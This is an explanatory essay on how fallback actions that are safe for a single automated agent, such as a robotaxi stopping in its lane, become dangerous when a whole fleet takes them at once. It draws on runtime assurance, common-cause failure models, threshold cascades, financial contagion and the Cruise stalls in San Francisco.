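# Fallback actions that are safe for one agent and unsafe when a whole fleet takes them at once

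## What is a fallback, and when is it safe for a single machine?

A driverless car reaches a junction half closed by roadworks, and its software cannot determine which lane is open. The car stops, switches on its hazard lights and waits until the view clears or a member of the operator's staff answers its query. On an ordinary street this is sensible, because the drivers behind can go round after a short delay. It is no longer sensible when every car on the street stops in the same minute, because then no car can get past the others.

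The stop is a *fallback*, the action an automated agent takes when it can no longer rely on its normal behaviour. As a fallback, a trading program might withdraw its price quotes, a power inverter (the device that feeds a solar panel's output into the grid) might disconnect, and an AI model might refuse a request. A *trigger* is the condition that makes the agent switch to its fallback, such as a failed sensor, a sudden price move, a dip in voltage or a lost network connection. Many such agents belong to a *fleet*, a large number of agents that share an environment and often software, an operator or a supplier. A robotaxi company's cars are a fleet, and so are thousands of inverters on one grid, even if they have different owners.

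Engineers call a machine *fail-safe* if it stops when something breaks. On a train, for example, air pressure in the brake pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. This design suits machines that do no harm standing still. An aircraft can't safely stop in mid-flight, so its flight controls have to be *fail-operational*, which means they keep working with reduced function after a failure, at least long enough to land.

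A driverless car's safe state is a stop, but it needs power, brakes, steering and some view of the road to get there. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's reference document better known as J3016, gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to come to a stop. J3016 also allows for a limp-home mode, in which the car carries out its fallback with limited speed or steering.

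### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Control engineering has an exact account of when a fallback is safe, called *runtime assurance*. A monitor watches a complex controller and hands over to a simpler, trusted one before the machine crosses a safety limit. A standard form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper on "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

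Sha illustrated the principle with a sorting program. A fast, complex routine sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the output has the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slow, formally verified routine sorts the list again. The final output is always correct, whatever the fast routine does, and the slow routine sets a lower bound on performance.

A bad sort costs nothing until somebody uses it. A moving machine is harder, since a car that has accelerated towards a wall cannot discard the result and start again. The check has to come early, while the simple controller still has time to act. Simplex arranges this with four elements:

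1. The *complex controller* runs the machine in normal operation. It may be a neural network or some other method that performs well and that nobody has been able to verify.
2. The *simple controller* can do less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine within its safety limits. Teaching slides based on Sha's, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, label it the "fallback" subsystem.
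3. The *monitor*, which the technical literature usually calls a decision module, compares the state of the machine in every control cycle with the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover.
4. The *switching rule* leaves the complex controller in charge only while the machine is certain to remain in that set. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

The arrangement depends on the simple core. According to Foo's summary of the 2001 paper in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing development effort among several different versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. The deciding factor is whether a simple, reliable component handles the critical functions.

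*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the condition using two sets of states. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The *recoverable* states, written R, are a subset of the admissible states. If the system starts in R, the simple controller keeps it in R. R is smaller because physical systems have inertia. A car one metre from a wall at 50 kilometres an hour may still be in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Designers commonly shrink R by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long one control cycle lasts. The monitor switches to the simple controller as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

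An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose that the simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, and that the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 22.5 metres, so the car can recover from any greater distance. The monitor checks ten times a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, by which time the car has covered about 1.5 metres and its stopping distance has grown to 23.1 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller at about 24.6 metres, because if it waited until 22.5 metres it might switch one cycle too late.

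If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, whatever the complex controller outputs. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), this guarantee requires the simple controller and the monitor to execute correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system fault that crashes the simple controller or the monitor removes the protection.

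Later work has loosened some of the requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the simple controller, which lets designers use a neural network even as the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach in which the system can revert at any time to its most recently computed safe trajectory. The basic pattern has nonetheless lasted. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it to systems built from components when it was already two decades old, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the operational basis for controlling machines that contain learned parts.

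All of this depends on the environment. On an icy road the car in the example might brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, which would double its stopping distance to 45 metres. A recoverable set computed for dry tarmac would then be dangerously large. One computed for ice would be safe everywhere, but on a dry day the car would brake for obstacles that it had ample room to deal with. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by constructing the set during operation to fit the context, and notes that the practical value of Simplex depends on how conservative the estimate is. For a single machine, an over-cautious trigger mostly reduces performance, so designers who are unsure have good reason to set it to act early.

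The proof also covers only one machine. In the standard design, each physical process has its own complex controller, simple controller and monitor. Researchers have since extended runtime assurance to groups of agents, but the usual proof treats everything outside the machine, including other agents, as a given environment. In the braking example, the obstacle stays still and no lorry follows close behind. The recoverable set is correct only if other agents behave as the designers assumed.

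### The minimal risk condition and its missing floor

For driverless cars the end point of the fallback has a name of its own, and a dispute about what deserves it. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the automated driving system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 the system must carry out the fallback without a person and reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International defined this in April 2021 as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle after the fallback. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". (J3016 uses "fallback" for the response and "minimal risk condition" for the state in which the car ends up. In the wider sense used here, the fallback includes the stop.)

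The 2021 definition added the words "stable, stopped". *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, quotes the older text, which says only "a condition". Neither wording specifies where the car should stop. According to a note to the 2021 definition, the outcome will vary with the failure and the surroundings. The car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes first, or even drive back to its depot.

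In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard, and he proposed splitting it in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given all its constraints, including those of its own driving system. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for defects in the driving system. The expected condition provides the minimum standard, under which the car should stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings make that impossible.

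Smith's examples show how what a driving system can attain may differ from what is expected of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true when a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors and the driving system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do. Smith would have it do so, but he would still count the stop as a failure of the driving system, because an otherwise sound car on an open road should have reached the shoulder.

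Smith argued that without the floor, level 4 becomes a tautology. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can achieve, every system that reliably stops achieves it. A car that can only brake in its lane when its human driver fails to respond would then qualify for level 4, though it has long been the textbook case of level 3. J3016 partly supports this complaint. When the person in a level 3 car fails to take over and the car brakes to a halt in its path, SAE International classes the manoeuvre as a "failure mitigation strategy", but the same halt by a level 4 system can count as a minimal risk condition.

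The objection to J3016 is that it fails to separate two of its own levels. A defender can reply that J3016 is a taxonomy and sets no requirements, so a rule about where to stop belongs elsewhere. That describes the document fairly but does not answer the objection. Smith concedes a more practical difficulty, which is that his test depends on a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is hard to say on which side a brake actuator falls.

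Other bodies have changed the wording without setting a minimum level of safety. The British standards body's definition, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), refers to the risk of "a collision or other loss". This is wider than SAE's "crash" and could plausibly cover a car that delays an ambulance without touching anything. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Documents from that process use the term *mitigated* risk condition, which is more modest because a risk can be reduced without being the lowest available. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, says the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition but not the state it must end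 in, which could be a stop in the lane. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting, noted that, as a result, the regulatory text did not require a report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place.

J3016 has also changed. The September 2026 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), summarises level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk", and states that it is not a safety standard.

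For a single car, there is still a good case for stopping, even in the lane. Braking removes the energy that makes a crash severe. It also requires less information than changing lanes, which is safe only if the space alongside is clear, and a car that has lost its side view cannot check that. Once stopped, the car needs only its brakes to stay still, and the operator has time to help. The strength of this case depends on the road. In J3016's example of a fast car on a motorway, the vehicle leaves the active lanes before it stops, since the traffic behind has little time to react. On a slow city street, a short stop in the lane may well be the lowest-risk choice.

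Smith's objection concerns whether such a halt deserves the name and the level, so it does not overturn this point. He raised it again after Waymo's robotaxis stalled during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a system is arguably level 3 if it would pause in an active lane where a human driver would not. He separately warns that such a jam may be hard to clear with an approach that treats each vehicle as independent.

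The argument for the single car depends on that independence. A halt in the lane carries little risk because the drivers behind have working cars and room to steer round. Similarly, one trading program can withdraw because others go on quoting prices, and one inverter can disconnect because the remaining generators make up the loss. Each of these fallbacks is *individually safe*, meaning that its risk is acceptable when one agent takes it and the others behave normally. The Simplex proof and the definition of a minimal risk condition both assume this normal behaviour by the other agents but do not establish it.

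## Why can an action that is safe for one be unsafe for all at once?

Whether a fallback stays safe when other agents take it depends on how fast the harm grows with their number. Suppose a fleet has N agents, and H(k) is the expected harm when k of them are in fallback at the same moment. H(k) is an average over places and times, because twenty cars stopped in twenty side streets do less damage than twenty stopped on one bridge. A fallback is *individually safe* if H(1) is acceptable, and *jointly unsafe* if H(k) is unacceptable for some larger k.

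Almost any kind of harm rises with k, the number of agents that fall back at once, so a rise alone is little evidence that simultaneous fallbacks are especially dangerous. It is more useful to compare H(k), the harm from k simultaneous fallbacks, with k × H(1), the harm from the same number of fallbacks happening one at a time on different days. Anyone who accepts the single fallbacks has in effect accepted that total, so the concern is when H(k) is well above it.

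### What a test of one agent leaves out

A test of one agent, with all the others behaving normally, measures H(1). Repeating it a million times measures H(1) very precisely but doesn't constrain H(2) or H(800). Suppose there are two fleets of 800 cars. In one, each stopped car delays other road users by five minutes in total, however many cars have stopped. In the other, the delay is also five minutes per stopped car until 20 cars have stopped. Then the district's traffic locks, and the delay rises to five hours per stopped car. Every single-car test gives the same result for both fleets, because the difference is in the streets and can't be found by inspecting a car.

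Records of a whole fleet contain a little more, because in some hours two or three cars stand still at once. But they cover only the values of k that have occurred, and extrapolating from them can go badly wrong. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, give the example of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close for more than 18 months. The engineering firm Arup later measured the sway as more people walked across. Up to 156 walkers, the sway increased only slightly with each added person, but with ten more people it increased much faster. Extrapolating from a trial with 150 people would therefore have underestimated the sway under a larger crowd.

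Current robot designs still test the fallback agent by agent. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that tries a series of fallbacks when it can find no admissible action. It first makes a safe stop, which its designers have verified in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. If that fails, it backs up to an earlier position, then searches for a new plan, and finally requests a human teleoperator. The paper treats the frequency of fallback as a main measure of performance, alongside the collision rate, because a robot that is safe only by stopping constantly is useless. This measure is sensible for one robot, but it doesn't show whether a fleet's robots stop at the same time, since 800 stops spread over a month and 800 stops in one minute of that month give the same frequency.

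*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if it requires one ability from each. Checking components one by one therefore gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. A row of stopped cars doesn't combine abilities in this way, so the theorem supports the logical point about testing but doesn't show how H(k) behaves in a street or a market.

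### Four routes to steep growth

The most obvious reason is that the agents share space. On a street with two lanes in one direction, a stopped car closes one lane and the traffic merges into the other. A second car stopped beside it closes the street. The second stop does far more harm than the first, although both cars did the same thing. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) use public records and municipal reports to show that the fallbacks of driverless cars have obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. They accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but crash statistics would not reveal the harms they describe.

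Two cars can block each other even when both are working properly. In an example from *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two automated cars plan paths that cross at a junction without signals. Each car's safety monitor takes over, which prevents a collision. Each car then waits for the other, and neither moves, because deciding which goes first requires a view of the whole junction, which neither monitor has. *CoSafe* attributes such failures to "locally reasonable yet jointly incompatible decisions". Its remedy is a roadside unit that sends one car ahead and slows the other. A rule that every car in doubt must stop cannot do this, because it gives both cars the same instruction.

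A shared service can also disappear when too many of its providers withdraw at once. Suppose ten market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, divide a market's orders equally. When k of them withdraw, each of the others faces 10/(10 − k) times its former load. One withdrawal adds 11 per cent to the load, and five double it. Nine leave a single trader with ten times the usual orders, and if that trader withdraws too, no market makers remain. On a power grid, the harm begins more suddenly. Operators keep generating capacity in reserve, so disconnected inverters do little harm until the lost output exceeds the reserve, and then customers lose power.

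Many fallbacks are safe only because someone comes to end them, and the number of rescuers is limited. Suppose a city has ten recovery trucks, each of which needs an hour to remove a car. If ten cars are stranded at once, each blocks the road for an hour. If 800 are stranded at once, clearing them takes 80 hours, and they block the road for a total of 32,400 car-hours, compared with 800 if they had broken down one at a time. With a fixed number of rescuers, the total delay grows roughly with the square of k. The same limit applies to the staff who answer driverless cars' questions remotely and to the teleoperator on the last rung of the robot's ladder.

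The remaining route changes k itself, because one agent's fallback can worsen the condition that triggers the same fallback in others. A trading program that sells because the price is falling pushes the price down further. An inverter that disconnects because the grid is short of power worsens the shortage. A few agents in fallback then trigger it in more, and the eventual harm depends on how many end up in fallback. The routes can also combine, as when stranded cars block the street that the recovery trucks need.

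### Common causes

A steep H(k) does no damage if k stays small. The usual argument that it will stay small assumes that agents enter fallback independently. In a fleet of 800 agents, each in fallback with probability 0.001 in a given hour, the average number in fallback is 0.8. If the agents are independent, the chance that 20 or more are in fallback in the same hour is about 10⁻²¹, which the operator could reasonably ignore.

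That tiny number comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only when the events are independent. Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several components fail together. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, attribute such failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that carries it to more than one component. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sorts coupling mechanisms into functional (shared equipment or inputs), spatial (shared location) and human (shared designers, maintenance crews or procedures). A robotaxi fleet has all three, because its cars use one network, drive in one city and run software from one team.

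Spacing changes out also lowers the risk that one error disables every unit. In an example from the guide, a plant services three pumps one at a time, a month apart, and tests each one a month after its service. Staff will then probably discover an error made on the first pump before the same error can disable the third. A software update that reaches every car overnight leaves no time to find an error in one car before it affects the others.

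An agent that enters fallback has not necessarily failed, since it may be doing exactly what its designers intended. The mathematics carries over all the same, because it needs only a probability of switching. The simplest version is the *beta-factor model*, which was also the first that analysts applied to common causes. It takes the total failure probability of one component, Q, and assigns a fraction β of it to causes that hit every component in the group:

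- a given component fails from an independent cause with probability (1 − β) × Q;
- all the components fail together with probability β × Q;
- common causes never produce any number in between.

Suppose β is 0.1, so a tenth of each agent's fallback probability comes from a cause that affects all of them. With Q at 0.001, all 800 agents switch to fallback together with probability 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is once in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous operation. The average number in fallback is still 0.8, with 0.72 from independent causes and 0.08 from the common one.

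An operator who watched only the average count would see no difference between the two fleets. Thirty days of records would have a 93 per cent chance of containing no mass switch, and in ordinary hours the count would rarely exceed five. The effect on harm depends on how H grows with k. If harm is proportional to k, it averages 0.8 units an hour with or without the common cause. If it grows with the square of k, it averages about 1.4 units an hour for independent agents and about 65 for the fleet with the common cause, nearly all of it from the one hour in 10,000 when the mass switch occurs.

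Improving individual agents may not help much. If engineers halve the independent part of the fallback probability, the average number of agents in fallback drops from 0.8 to 0.44, but the mass switch still happens every 14 months.

The beta-factor model is crude, as the guide acknowledges, because it assumes that a common cause fails every component. Experience in nuclear plants shows that this does not always happen. The guide finds the model reasonably accurate in some cases for groups of up to three or four components, and too pessimistic for larger ones. For a fleet of eight hundred, the model therefore exaggerates the size of the event, but not necessarily the danger. Assuming that all components fail together is cautious for a plant with redundant pumps, which loses its cooling only when all of them fail, but a fleet may be in trouble long before every agent has switched.

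Another model in the guide, the binomial failure rate model, allows for partial events. A shock arrives at some rate, and each component then fails with a fixed probability. If each agent's common-cause probability is still 10⁻⁴ an hour, shocks that switch fewer agents must arrive more often:

| Chance that a shock switches a given agent | Average number of agents that switch | Average time between shocks |
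|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 800 | 14 months |
| 50 per cent | 400 | 7 months |
| 10 per cent | 80 | 6 weeks |

The average number of agents in fallback is 0.8 in every row. For a fleet that becomes unsafe when 50 agents are in fallback at once, the last row is the worst, and the beta-factor model, which is supposed to be pessimistic, would understate the frequency of dangerous events about tenfold.

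### Cascades

The nuclear guide distinguishes common causes from cascades, in which the state of one component causes the next to fail. The standard model of a cascade comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. For an automated agent, the threshold is the number of others that must be in fallback before its own trigger fires. Often nobody has chosen this number directly. It follows from the trigger setting and from how much each agent's switch to fallback disturbs the shared environment.

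Suppose each of 100 agents switches to its fallback once a certain number of others have switched, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 switches without any prompting. That is enough for the agent with threshold 1 to switch, those two are enough for the agent with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have switched. If the agent with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent would still switch, but it would be the only one, because every other agent would need at least two others to switch first.

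Granovetter gives a general rule for finding the end point. Let r(t) be the proportion that has switched by step t, and F(x) the proportion of agents whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade. At every level L from 0 to N − 1, the number of agents with a threshold of L or less must be greater than L. In the original group, two agents have a threshold of 1 or less, so the cascade passes level 1. In the altered group there is only one, and it stops.

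The average threshold is almost the same in the two groups, at 49.5 and 49.51. An engineer who knew only the agents' average sensitivity could not tell whether a disturbance would stop at one agent or spread to all 100. Granovetter warned against inferring a crowd's character from what it does. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, though only one person's threshold differs. For the same reason, an incident that stopped at one agent is weak evidence that a fleet resists cascades. It may have stopped because of a lucky gap in the thresholds, which the next change of settings may close.

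Part of this extreme sensitivity comes from the assumption that agents respond to their thresholds without error. Macy and Evtushenko reran the model with some randomness (an average error rate of about 3 per cent in one setting), so that an agent near its threshold might switch early, fail to switch, or switch back. The outcomes became less sensitive to a single missing threshold. Randomness could also start a cascade in a group with no instigator, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. In their simplest example of such a group, every agent has a threshold of 1, so all are ready to follow one other agent, but none starts until one switches by mistake.

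Machines of one make often share a trigger setting, so they are closer to that group than to the evenly spread crowd. Suppose each of the 800 cars stops once 20 others have stopped. Independent faults will practically never stop 20 at once, but if a broken radio mast stops 25 cars in one area, the other 775 will stop too. An early trigger suits a single machine, but in a group it acts as a low threshold, which makes a full cascade more likely.

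In the simple model, every agent reacts to the total number of agents in fallback, but a real car reacts mostly to the cars on its own street. Granovetter recognised that when an equilibrium is unstable, the pattern of connections can matter more than individual thresholds. A cascade may therefore stop at the edge of a district, even if it would have continued had every car reacted to the citywide total.

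### The same argument in finance

Economists have studied this problem in banks, whose usual fallback is to lend less. *Financial Regulation in a System Context* (Morris and Shin, 2008) starts with two banks. Bank 2 has lent money to Bank 1 and also holds other loans, some of which go bad. The losses reduce Bank 2's equity, the cushion that absorbs losses, so the prudent response is to reduce its lending in proportion. In an invented example, a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 10 loses 2, which leaves assets of 98 and equity of 8. To restore the ratio of ten to one, it must cut its assets by another 18, to 80.

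Some of that cut falls on Bank 1, whose own creditworthiness has not changed. Bank 1 loses funding and has to replace it or sell assets. If it has no other lenders and can sell only at fire-sale prices, the effect is the same as a run. Morris and Shin conclude that actions which make one institution sounder may undermine the stability of the whole system. Shin (2009) likewise attributes the failure of the British lender Northern Rock to creditors who prudently reduced their exposure to risk.

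Morris and Shin's other case is Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank that collapsed in March 2008. Its capital exceeded the supervisory standard even when it was sold, according to a letter from Christopher Cox, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The lenders' fallback was to stop lending. The resulting run destroyed the bank, but Morris and Shin point out that it did help to protect the funds of the bank's investors.

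Bank supervision before the crisis rested largely on the idea that a system of safe banks is a safe system. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* calls this a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. A bank acts prudently when it sells an asset whose risk has risen, but if many banks do so, the price collapses. Andrew Crockett, a central banker whom Morris and Shin cite, objected that the idea does not explain how all the institutions can be sound at the same time. In the notation used here, the idea is that an acceptable H(1) for every bank guarantees an acceptable H(k).

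Creditors also react to what they expect other creditors to do. In a 2000 lecture, Lawrence Summers imagined investors who each stake $10 and gain $1 if the borrower survives. Anyone who withdraws today gets the $10 back, but anyone who stays loses it all if more than a third withdraw, because the borrower then fails. Everyone could stay or everyone could leave, and Summers thought the good outcome was much more robust. Morris and Shin reached the opposite result with a model that adds the share of investors who must stay to the loss from staying when others leave, measured as a fraction of the payoff from success. In their benchmark case, a run follows if the sum is more than 1. In Summers's example, the sum is 2/3 + 10/11, or about 1.58.

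This part of the theory only partly applies to machines. A robotaxi does not base its decision to stop on whether it expects others to stop. The effects through balance sheets and prices are the closer parallel because they do not require such expectations.

Danielsson and Shin use *endogenous risk* to mean risk from shocks that arise and grow within a system. It appears when individuals react to their environment and their reactions change it, as happened on the Millennium Bridge. Each walker pushes slightly sideways, about once a second in each direction, and in a random crowd these pushes largely cancel. When a gust moved the deck, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment. Their combined push moved the deck further, and they adjusted again. Danielsson and Shin argue that this feedback makes it nearly certain that people will walk in step once enough of them are on the bridge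 and a gust arrives, even though a thousand people walking independently would almost never do so by chance.

They compare the usual approach to financial risk with roulette, in which no bet affects the wheel. A market in distress is more like poker, because the outcome depends on the other players. Their main example is the stock market crash of October 1987, when many funds used portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. The rule works for a fund that is small relative to the market, but about $100 billion followed formal programs of this kind, around 3 per cent of the market's value before the crash. In the three trading days before the crash, prices fell by about 10 per cent, and the programs required some $12 billion of sales. The funds had sold only about $4 billion, so a large volume of orders was waiting when the market opened on Monday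 19 October. Much of the share market then stopped working, and the rule could no longer provide the intended protection.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes risk in equilibrium as a fixed point. Traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions produce that same risk. Granovetter's condition F(r) = r has the same form.

Regulators have sometimes treated the trigger for a fallback action as the hazard. British life insurers had to show they could survive a further 25 per cent fall in the market, and an insurer close to failing that test had reason to sell shares. The authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and weakened it in the summer of 2002 to prevent forced sales.

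People agree more about the cause of the problem than about how to fix it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the promise of system-wide tools is overstated because they cannot make up for banks that hold too little capital and are too complex to understand. This view is partly compatible with the case for system-wide tools, since a bank with more capital can absorb a loss without cutting its lending so sharply, which raises its threshold for switching. But stronger banks help the system only if they are less likely to switch together, just as better sensors help a fleet only if they also reduce the common cause of switching.

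### Where the argument does not apply

If harm grows only in proportion to k, correlated switching does not change the average harm. Eight hundred robot lawnmowers in 800 private gardens may all stop after the same faulty update. Each owner has an uncut lawn, and no owner is worse off because the other mowers have stopped. The harm comes on one day instead of being spread over a year, but the total is no larger. This holds only while the mowers share nothing that affects the harm. If every owner needs the same repair service, harm can also arise through the rescue route, and it is no longer proportional to k.

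Some fallbacks relieve the resource that the agents share. If programs on an overloaded data network respond by sending less, each switch to the fallback eases the overload and makes the next switch less likely. The same happens when appliances turn themselves off during a power shortage. Here H(k) may fall as k rises, at least until so many appliances have switched off that the grid has too much power. The effect of many agents switching depends on the direction of this feedback, which can differ between fallbacks that look alike. Disconnecting a heater eases a power shortage, but disconnecting a solar inverter worsens it.

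The argument is also weaker when agents differ. The Systemic Risk Centre observes that people in a market usually react to the same event in different ways. Some buy when others sell, and the shock fades. Danielsson and Shin accept that a risk manager can then treat risk as coming from outside the market. They add that risk controls exist for crises, when positions and strategies have often become alike, so a record of calm periods is a poor guide to whether agents will differ in a crisis.

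Finally, a fallback with a large H(k) may still be safer than carrying on. If dense smoke blinds the cameras of 800 cars, the cars are probably more dangerous moving than stopped. The fallback should be compared with the best alternative those agents have at that moment. If it is jointly unsafe but still their least bad choice, removing it would make matters worse.

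## What happened when robotaxi fleets lost contact with their servers?

In San Francisco, robotaxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stalled in groups on public roads in 2022 and 2023. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on one evening in March 2026. The 2022 stalls followed a loss of contact with Cruise's servers, but the evidence for that cause is weaker in the later cases. The cause matters because splitting a fleet across separate networks would help when a shared failure stops many cars, but would do little when cars queue behind one another.

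### San Francisco, 2022

In early 2022 Cruise opened its driverless rides in San Francisco to selected members of the public. Each car drove itself but kept a data link to the company. On the evening of 18 May, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers, or remotely steer stopped cars to the side of the road.

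Every car therefore lost remote help at the same time, just when the cars needed it. Cruise disputed part of this account. A spokesperson told WIRED that the cars "were able to move over" using other fallback systems, whereas the documents describe cars stopped in the street. Both could be true of different cars, but Cruise did not answer questions about the incidents in which its cars had stopped in traffic.

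That month a Cruise employee wrote anonymously to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether robotaxi companies may charge for rides. The employee alleged that Cruise lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. Just over two weeks after the May outage, the CPUC gave Cruise permission to charge for rides. It did not say whether it had considered the letter.

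On the night of 28 June, nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped working over 90 minutes. As many as 20 of them blocked a downtown street, some on pedestrian crossings. According to an eyewitness report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the 20 cars were at the corner of Gough and Fulton streets for about two hours. Cruise recovered its cars through remote assistance and by sending people to fetch them, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours*.

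Calvin Hu, a driver whom WIRED interviewed, came upon another group of stopped Cruise cars near Golden Gate Park that night. Two were in front of him at a green light, a third was in the next lane, and several more had stopped behind him. They trapped Hu, another driver and a bus for disabled passengers. Hu could not legally go round the cars in front because the others had taken the same fallback in the space he needed. He eventually drove over the kerb of the central reservation, and he estimates that the blockade lasted at least 15 minutes.

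According to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of the press reports, Cruise lost contact with its cars at least four times from May 2022 onward. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who proposed a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, told WIRED that the outages might breach Cruise's permits. California required operators to certify that each car had a two-way communication link with the employee overseeing it.

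In January 2023, city officials wrote to the CPUC asking it to slow the planned expansion. They said the city had received reports of 92 separate incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022. Most happened on streets with many crashes or on streets with buses or trams, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). The count is weak evidence of how often cars stopped together, because it includes other kinds of incidents, such as a car running over a fire hose. It also leaves out incidents that nobody reported.

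### North Beach, August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless services around the clock. The next night about ten Cruise cars came to a standstill on two narrow streets in North Beach, a busy nightlife district, according to Fortune (2023). NBC Bay Area describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street and others trying to manoeuvre out of tight spots.

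Cruise first blamed the phone network, saying that the crowd at the Outside Lands music festival, about four miles away in Golden Gate Park, had used up wireless capacity and delayed its connection to the cars. When Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Cruise what had happened, a company manager replied that the festival had affected mobile coverage and the "ability for RA [remote assistance] advisors to route cars", according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. Police confirmed that festival crowds had overloaded the network, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article in the AI Incident Database.

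Five days after the jam, Cruise gave a different account, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). A pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians came into contact with it and prolonged the stop. Other Cruise cars, which were collecting or dropping off passengers, queued behind it. Limited bandwidth then delayed the advisers' guidance to several cars. The cars resumed their trips after about 15 minutes.

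The revised account fits better than the original with Cruise's claim that its cars could drive without remote advisers and would try to pull off the road if the network failed. If that is true, a slow connection alone should not have immobilised ten cars in traffic. But a car that has stopped to request remote advice needs the connection, and it will block the street until it receives a reply. On this account, the phone network lengthened the jam but did not cause the first stop.

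Cruise had an interest in blaming a pedestrian the week after its expansion won approval, and the press reports contain no independent check of its logs. A survey of failed stops by Tandon and colleagues, which cites a California court case for this event, gives a somewhat different account, in which around ten cars stopped operating at the same time and could not clear the road. Peskin responded to the new explanation by saying that the cause of the stop made no difference, because Cruise's remote assistants still could not reach the cars in time to move them. He was right about the delay to traffic, but the cause matters to a designer because ten cars losing a network together is a common-cause failure, while nine cars stopping behind a tenth is a cascade, which can happen even with a perfect network.

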